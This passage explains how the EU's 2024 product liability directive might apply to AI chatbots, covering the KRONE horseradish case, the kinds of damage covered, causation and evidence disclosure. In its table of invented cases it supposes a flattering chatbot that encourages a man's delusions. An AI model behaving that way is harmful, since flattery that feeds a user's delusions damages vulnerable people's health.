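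The directive also covers harm that involves more than one party. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a company's liability. Suppose a propagandist plants a dangerous false remedy on the web, a defective chatbot repeats it, and a reader is hurt. The developer couldn't reduce what it owes by blaming the propagandist, even if "misuse" is an accurate label for what the propagandist did.

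It is less certain whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned an Austrian newspaper that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the advice was a service and the newspaper merely its medium, so the paper was not a defective product. The reader could still rely on other grounds, such as fault.

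Recital 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that information is not a product. A developer could therefore argue that its chatbot, like a newspaper, only supplies information. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), by a group of law professors, takes a different view. Under its approach, a platform that merely displays a post with the wrong treatment time for a horseradish remedy should be protected as a newspaper would be. But if an AI system writes the remedy itself from several sources, or picks out the one wrong remedy among many correct ones because of an error in its training, its own functioning caused the injury and its manufacturer should be liable. The Court of Justice hasn't yet ruled on these questions.

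Even if chatbots are products, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property that the victim doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that she doesn't use for work. Psychological harm counts as personal injury only if it is medically recognised. Under Recital 24, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves.

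| What happens (invented cases) | Is it likely to count? |
|---|---|
| A reader burns her skin after following a remedy that a chatbot made up | Yes, as personal injury |
| A flattering chatbot encourages a man's delusions, and doctors diagnose an illness | Possibly, if he can show that a defect caused it |
| A saver loses money because of a false figure | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A voter believes an invented quotation | No |
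| A publisher loses readers to AI summaries | No, and only natural persons can claim |

The voter's false belief isn't an injury and doesn't damage her property or data. Being misled could count as a non-material loss, but the directive covers such losses only when they result from one of the listed kinds of damage, such as pain from a burn. The European Law Institute observes more generally that harm from manipulation will often fall outside the list. A poorer public debate fits the list even less. No particular person can show that the damage is hers, and no country may add it to the list when it turns the directive into national law.

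Causation would also be an obstacle. A false claim usually does damage through what a person decides to do after hearing it, and the directive leaves it to each country's law whether that decision breaks the causal link to the software. In most information harms, the person has also heard from many other sources. Voters who were wrong about a candidate would have to show that it was the chatbot that changed their minds, not a neighbour or a television programme.

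The directive does not affect contract law or national negligence rules, so people can still bring claims under them. Those claims again depend on whether the company was at fault, and therefore on what it knew. A separate EU proposal would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in cases involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Under the new directive, a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't make a defective product safe. The directive also helps people whose damage is on the list get evidence. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A reader with a burned ankle may therefore see a developer's test results, but a million people who believed the same chatbot about an election have no claim under the directive and no right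 to see those results.
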